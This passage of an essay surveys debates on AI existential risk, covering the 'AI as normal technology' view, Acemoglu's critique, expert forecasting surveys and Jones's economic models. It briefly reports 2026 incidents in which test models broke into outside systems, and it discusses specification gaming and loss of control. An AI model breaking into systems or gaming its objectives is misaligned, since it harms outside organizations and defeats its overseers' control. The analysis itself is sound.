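RAND's researchers treat control of physical systems as something an AI would need in addition to skill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a much broader argument on a similar distinction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed nearly every part of life, but the changes took decades, and people stayed in charge of them.

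Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, but they doubt that its effects on society will arrive as fast as its abilities, or that people will lose control of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that these doubts rest on largely separate arguments, one about economics and one about safety, so a person can accept either without the other. That matters for existential risk because only some of the dangers depend on AI spreading through the economy.

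### Electric motors and factories

The economic argument divides technological change into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product. Diffusion is the spread of the product into everyday use, including the changes people make to their work so that the product is useful. In a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Diffusion begins with individuals making simple apps for themselves and might end with software tailored to each person.

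Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI to the electrification of factories. Electric motors date from the 1880s, but factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners at first only replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that often required a new building, retrained workers and different management, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still ran.

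The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830 because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts, but still bills by the hour and has a partner check every clause, is much like the factory with one big motor. Existing laws and technology may also delay AI more than they delayed electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is entering a world that already has a lot of both, so the easy gains are often gone and what remains is hard to change. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs are well known.

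The comparison is a good reason to expect a delay but weak evidence of how long it will last. Most uses of AI don't require new buildings, and AI can help write the software and training materials needed to adopt it. If AI spread four times as fast as electric motors did, the 40-year delay would shrink to ten years, which is not much time to rewrite labor law or rebuild a tax system.

### Why no test score marks the point of danger

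In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to human-level AI in *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose test clearly showed that the project had succeeded and which soon had enormous consequences. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of success nor such rapid effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give governments no reason to act differently the next day.

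Their main reason is that capability differs from power. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. An AI's power depends on what people connect it to and let it do. They argue that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" conflates the two. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials or directing experiments, which an AI can do only if someone gives it the means.

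They have a similar complaint about OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so researchers can't determine this by testing the AI alone in a laboratory.

On this view, no score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index could show that AI had become dangerous. The view has since gained some support, because American unemployment was still only 4% a year after a model passed parity on GDPval in December 2025. But GDPval covers a limited part of office work, so this doesn't rule out sudden effects from a much broader system.

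The distinction between capability and power works less well for skills that are themselves ways of getting power. People decide which files a bookkeeping AI can open. But an AI that can take over a hardened network, as GPT-6 Astra can, might open files that nobody gave it access to, so its power depends partly on its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this to some extent. They want to develop an early warning system that detects when AI agents cross capability thresholds for large real-world effects in particular fields, and they say crossing a threshold is necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. This is quite close to how OpenAI uses its thresholds, and much further from the idea that the time to worry is when AI matches humans at work.

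### Can people keep control?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right values, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work. They also think companies will have strong business reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that regulators can add to those reasons where necessary.

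The break-ins of 2026 are mixed evidence. They illustrate the distinction between capability and power well, because the Claude models could attack outside organizations only after a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. But Anthropic gave them that power by accident. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose test agent got into Hugging Face's systems, had every reason to keep control of their models. The incidents are also hard to reconcile with the 2025 guide's claim that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed", because all of these models were being tested.

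When control fails, Narayanan and Kapoor want society to rely more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, than on restricting the technology. Resilience against hacking would include repairing software quickly and keeping good backups, which help whether or not the attacker uses AI. They argue that drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

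Resilience has a clear advantage when restrictions are likely to fail. If open-weight models match Astra's hacking ability within a year, as they may, limits on who can use Astra will only have given people time to make repairs. But resilience is less useful against an existential catastrophe. A country can recover from a cyberattack if its people are still alive and still run the country, which by definition is no longer true after an existential catastrophe. Protection against that kind of harm therefore has to come mostly from prevention.

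### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in AI itself.

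The "missing quadrant" is part of a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. According to Kapoor and colleagues, so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. STABL aims to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

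Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Suppose finding a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven. An AI that found drugs instantly would shorten the process by only 30%. Kapoor and his colleagues accept this kind of reply, but because institutions can change too, they would also ask whether people could make the testing faster without making it less safe.

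The biggest change is in the treatment of AI that automates AI research. The 2025 essay barely mentioned the possibility, and the guide explained that its authors didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. Automated AI research is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and his colleagues say AI has improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

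That result fits with AI's success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. The result is early, and Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers began to accept the papers, the case for treating AI research as a separate danger would be much stronger.

### Acemoglu's "distorted intelligence"

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, shares some of the economic skepticism. He told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". But he thinks today's systems are badly made, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is fairly easy to control. After the break-ins, he argued that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence.

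*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints Acemoglu's argument with replies by fellow economist Joshua Gans. Acemoglu says people confuse intelligence with pursuing goals independently, which even plants and insects do. Real intelligence, he argues, is general and well adapted to its surroundings. He suspects that companies have trained models to satisfy measures that can't fully describe what people want, so the models satisfy them in ways nobody authorized. He calls the result "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it.

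Acemoglu would therefore restrict AI use to safe areas and handle AI more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool. Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), the Norwegian version of his essay on the subject, compares AI to an impressive engine in a car that may have no working steering or brakes.

Gans replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an extremely capable AI pursues the trivial goal of making paperclips even though this harms everyone, and people who worry about AI safety have always had that combination in mind. Gans seems right, because a distorted goal does more damage in a more capable system. Acemoglu's diagnosis is therefore a poor reason to stop worrying about superintelligence.

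Acemoglu's prediction about malfunctions can also be checked, and so far the evidence is against it. The prediction implies that AI systems should become less reliable as they grow, but when OpenAI and Anthropic tested for the behavior behind the break-ins, their newer and generally more capable models misbehaved much less often. Both companies knew what to look for by then, so new kinds of failure could still become more common.

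Gans also argues that keeping AI inside walls would leave ordinary people without it, so most people couldn't experiment with it. He prefers to deal with problems as they arise, because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions". He admits to some bias, since the rules would probably have blocked an AI startup he has an interest in. His comparison with people understates the risk, because a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy, while one reckless employee can do only so much harm.

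Acemoglu also asks whose objectives an AI should serve, since the interests of AI executives differ from those of workers or people in poor countries. Gans agrees that people at AI companies build their own preferences into their models. If so, even a perfectly aligned AI might shift power toward whoever trained it, and training can't fix that.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

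Some critics think the debate about future catastrophe is itself harmful. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly writes that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and AI weapons. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who is much more enthusiastic about AI, agrees that talk of doom is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats.

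The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and their co-authors argue that predictions of imminent catastrophe are spurious and that the reckless race to build ever larger models is the greater threat. They are criticizing the forecasts more than defending the companies, so someone who agrees with them could still support slower development and stricter testing, as many people who fear extinction do.

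The distraction charge is about both motives and attention. Executives may well benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to end the world. That would be a reason to distrust what they say, but it wouldn't make the danger unreal, and many people who worry about it have no product to sell. Scott Alexander's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a response to an earlier Acemoglu article, mocks the assumption that AI can't be dangerous later because it is dangerous now.

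In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which they considered more pressing. The experiments couldn't show whether legislators and journalists, who have limited time, neglect one subject when they take up the other, so Mollick's complaint may still be true of them.

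A legal scholar writing on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic restrictions doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation, job losses and environmental damage.

### AI that never leaves the laboratory

Perhaps the most serious problem for the normal-technology view is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else. Diffusion is slow largely because thousands of organizations have to change how they work, but an AI developer is a single organization, run by enthusiasts, that adopts its own technology within days. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research work.

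Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so no improvement to its design can remove them. Even a highly capable model needs chips, customers and permission to run a clinical trial. This is a good answer to predictions of an overnight economic boom, but a much weaker one to the possibility that a company builds a misaligned system far more capable than anything society has prepared for, because that system could be dangerous before it had any customers. Their 2025 follow-up accepts that unlimited acceleration of AI methods is possible and that some effects might then be sudden.

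They also doubt that one country could gain a lasting advantage by building AGI first. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to work on AI, so secrets don't last, and in 2025 Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. If rivals always catch up that quickly, it is harder for one developer's AIs to dominate the world. But 6 to 12 months would be a long time if AI research became several times faster.

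### A billion users in four years

A second reply is that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that ChatGPT's growth slowed after its first months, taking about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. The later figures show that the slowdown didn't last.

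Their better argument is that "deployment is not diffusion". People can get access to a tool quickly, but they take much longer to change how they work. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. A majority of American doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

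These numbers are old for AI and may be much higher now. But the distinction still makes sense, and it explains how a billion people could use AI while most employment figures barely moved. Widespread access does matter for misuse, because criminals, like the attackers Britain's cyber agency described in November, need only the tool and don't have to reorganize an industry first.

### When control is expensive

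The last reply is that people may give up control they could have kept. Narayanan and Kapoor say people can choose to keep AI as a tool, and each company, taken separately, can do so. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors would displace any company that kept more people involved than it needed to. The economist Roger Myerson also warns, in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions. The normal-technology view relies on those institutions to set the pace.

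Self-driving cars show that oversight can survive competition, since a crash is visible and the company usually gets the blame. Oversight is more likely to erode where failures are hard to see. Inside Anthropic, for example, people review only a tiny fraction of the AI activity that monitoring systems flag, and no law or customer forces the company to review more.

### What each side expects to see

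| | AI as normal technology | Its critics |
|---|---|---|
| After a large jump in capability | Economic effects follow over decades | Effects come much sooner, starting inside AI companies |
| Automated AI research | Outside obstacles still limit what AI can do | AI could become far more capable before society adapts |
| Forecasting and persuasion | AI won't clearly beat trained people with simple tools | AI can go well beyond human performance |
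| Human oversight | Companies keep it because failures are costly | Competition gradually removes it |

Most of these predictions will take years to test, but the one about forecasting is already being challenged. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think trained teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this biological view of human ability. They argue that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, which now include AI.

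According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025, the professionals had been 20 points ahead. The tie is consistent with the prediction, and staying level for several years would strongly support it. A clear and growing AI lead would refute it.

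Even that would leave most of the normal-technology view intact, since a superb forecaster has no power unless people act on its forecasts. Automated AI research is a more important test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect that they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

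## What forecasters expect: the 2026 expert panel

While the professional forecasters who tied with AI this summer were predicting events a few months away, the Forecasting Research Institute asks people about dates as distant as 2100. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also has 60 "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments about world politics.

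The panel's ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results, including the estimated chance of a catastrophe under different levels of AI progress. Most surveys collect a single number, so nobody can tell how capable an AI the respondents had in mind.

### Two versions of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

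*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the more detailed descriptions of the scenarios from the panel's first survey, in 2025. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops cures for cancer by itself. Both scenarios describe what AI can do reliably and at a reasonable cost, whether or not anyone uses it.

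In the rapid scenario, AI equals the best people and has the physical skills it would need to keep operating without humans. The panel's answers are therefore poor evidence about AI that only matches ordinary office workers at computer work.

Bouchard objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious for a minimum because it described something close to AGI. A year later, parts of it look too modest. In the scenario, people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs in 2030, but GPT-6 Astra has already made progress on a famous problem about prime numbers. Other parts, such as robots that can unload a dishwasher, depend on machines that have improved more slowly than mathematical AI.

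### The chance of mass death

The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which would now be about 800 million. World War II killed roughly 3%. The median expert gave these chances of AI causing a catastrophe on that scale:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

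Under rapid progress, the risk is more than 12 times higher by 2030, and five times higher by 2050 and by 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, which Carlsmith also hoped for and Soares doubted.

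Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause, including war and disease. The median estimate was 15% by 2100 under rapid progress, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

Each column assumes that one scenario happens, so an overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is. In the first survey, the average expert expected that in 2030, 23% of the panel would say the rapid scenario best matched reality, 28% would choose the slow one, and the rest would choose a moderate one. Treating those shares as probabilities, and assuming the moderate scenario's risk lies between the other two, gives an overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of between 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians and combines answers from different surveys.

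### Smaller harms and weaker democracies

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts think there is an even chance that it will come by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by that date.

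Fifty deaths is close to the threshold in California's law, and a single airliner crash could kill more people than that. The larger catastrophe would kill 16 million times as many people, so the 62% figure is very weak evidence about human survival. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires AI that can do most jobs.

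The panel also expects AI to help criminals. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

The experts also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that rates countries' democracies, currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, which include the United States, India and Germany, would become authoritarian too. The more pessimistic panelists argued that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression more effective.

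This is the closest the survey came to measuring disempowerment, but it is only a rough proxy. Dictatorships have often fallen, and a country could keep its democratic rating while AI took over most important decisions.

### What the difference between the scenarios means

The survey's estimates of the risk this century, 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% with slow progress, don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by that much. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress will probably also imagine fierce competition between companies and weak regulation, and some of the extra risk may come from those. A government that slowed progress by law would be changing the regulation as well as the speed. If progress slowed only because investors ran out of money, the regulation might stay as weak as before.

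The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could still overtake the best humans in 2045. The 2% and 10% figures for 2100 therefore compare getting very capable AI soon with getting it later or never. Some of the difference between them may come from having more years to prepare.

Finally, the survey counted deaths, so a permanent takeover that left people alive wouldn't count toward the 10%. Even if the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear most were certain, the panel's numbers could be the same. But a war that killed a billion people would count even if humanity recovered completely. Existential risk could therefore be higher or lower than the 10% figure.

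### Why other surveys give different answers

The best-known earlier figure comes from a question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Like the survey's dates for human-level AI, these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

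Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased toward alarm. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made people underestimate how robust its methods were. The survey's own checks found similar response rates across most groups of researchers, which makes a large bias from who chose to answer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

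A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to show much less concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked them to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk. The answers are older than the paper, since Tech Brew (2025) was already reporting on the survey in April 2025. More importantly, the question doesn't measure how likely researchers think any risk is. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of mass disinformation might well name disinformation. The team says in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not for their predictive power.

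People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and thinkers in that field, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is tiny seldom choose to work on reducing it, so this group would give high estimates even if most experts disagreed.

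The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

| Who | Outcome | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
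| Skeptics in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Concerned experts in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
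| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% (median) |

Different definitions of catastrophe explain some of the spread. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, far above the panel's 1% by 2030. According to the University of Queensland (2026), "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed), or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

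The two groups in the collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160, a gap that definitions can't explain. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

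Field suggests that better explanations would help. That may be right, but worry could also come before knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only 10% of the people Field invited took part, and the safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

Despite disagreement about the odds, support for caution seems fairly broad. About half of Field's respondents wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" or never. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Neither result implies that most researchers expect a catastrophe, since a person could want slower progress because of a 1% risk of extinction or because of concern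 about jobs.

### The warnings of September 2026

Much higher numbers reached the public in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

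Others in the field agreed. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was joining its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

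The highest estimates come with conditions that headlines can easily omit. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) says that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date.

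These estimates conflict sharply with the panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 at more than 10%.

Company researchers have seen models that the panelists haven't, which is a reason to take them seriously, but those who speak out are probably more worried than their colleagues. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of how widespread the concern is, because 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it. It warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. It does not give a probability of disaster.

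Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but Axios points out that prominent figures had been giving similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction.

Axios adds that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as they would an engineer's warning that one flight in ten will crash. Unlike the engineer's figure, which would come from counting crashes, Hubinger's is a judgment about something that has never happened.

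### How far to trust the numbers

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term predictions that experts and superforecasters had made in 2022. By mid-2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, so their records so far give no reason to prefer either group's estimates of long-term risk. Accuracy over three years is also only weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

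The panel seems to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

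In another example, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in the spring that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. If experts tend to underestimate the pace of progress, the table's rapid column deserves more weight than they would give it.

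The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute in which people gave a median of 5% when asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and included examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Connacher Murphy, who helps run the panel, replied that this problem is particular to measuring very small probabilities, and that the panel is testing how much wording affects its own results. The panel's median of 0.08% for slow progress suggests that its members are at least willing to use small numbers.

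The panel's answers about timing still don't fit together well. In the spring survey, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on most non-physical tasks, experts gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did arrive, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. That implies about a 20% chance by 2039. Yet the same panel had given the more demanding rapid scenario 23% by 2030. Part of the explanation is that the rapid scenario only had to be the best match among three choices. Experts were also predicting what share of panelists would choose it, which Bouchard points out isn't a probability. The institute later changed its report to make this clear.

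Opinions can also shift quickly. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard, where Soares gave a 13-minute talk on extinction risk and then answered questions. The median estimate of existential risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the effect, since the average rose by only about six points. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

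When people don't give numbers, they usually describe risks with words such as "serious" or "remote", which hide disagreement. Two people can both call a risk serious when one means 1% and the other 50%. Surveying the same panel repeatedly also shows who changes their mind and why, an advantage Sarma and colleagues emphasize. But a median can make a divided group appear to agree. In the panel's early surveys, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

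The ratio between the scenarios is probably more reliable than either column alone. If a question's wording doubled everyone's estimates, the risk under rapid progress would still be five times the risk under slow progress. But people who see two scenarios side by side may assume that their answers should differ, which could distort the ratio.

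## How much risk justifies action: Jones's economic models

Whether a risk is serious enough to act on depends on how likely it is, what people would gain by taking it, and what it would cost to reduce. Someone might therefore want companies to build AI despite a 1% chance that it kills everyone, or want to stop them over a much smaller risk. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose growth theory underlies several models of the intelligence explosion, has modeled both whether to take the risk and how much to spend reducing it. Neither model includes a threshold such as human parity, so a 1% chance of extinction counts the same whether it comes from a narrow hacking tool or a superintelligence.

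### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could make consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with the usual 2%, but that each year of using it brings some chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × *v* < *g*

Here δ is the chance of extinction from one more year of use, *g* is the growth that year brings, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, Jones puts *v* at about 6, because standard estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is therefore 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year.

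As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which converts consumption *c* into well-being:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

Death counts as zero well-being, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than death. The exponent γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. If average consumption is set to 1 and *v* is 6, the average American's well-being is 6 today, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

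This makes a large difference. If the risk is 1% a year and utility is logarithmic, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but has a one-in-three chance of killing them all. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. At 2% a year they shouldn't start in either case, because 2% × 6 is more than the 10% growth rate. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so these results mainly show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

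In a second version, people take one gamble. AI either kills everyone immediately or improves life from then on. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (expected well-being without AI ÷ well-being if AI goes well)

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

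Jones dislikes the log case because it implies that any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption. Many economists use a γ above 1. But Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that studies of how the value of life rises with income imply a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8, which would favor even bigger gambles. Those studies compare people with ordinary incomes, so they provide little evidence about whether someone 55 times richer would still want more.

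### Why longer lives change the answer

In the last column of the table, AI medicine halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Extra years stay valuable to people even after they have enough possessions. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units" because a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI.

Most of the 29% and 26.5% comes from longer lives. The model discounts future well-being by 1% a year, plus the yearly chance of dying. Halving that chance from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a life worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

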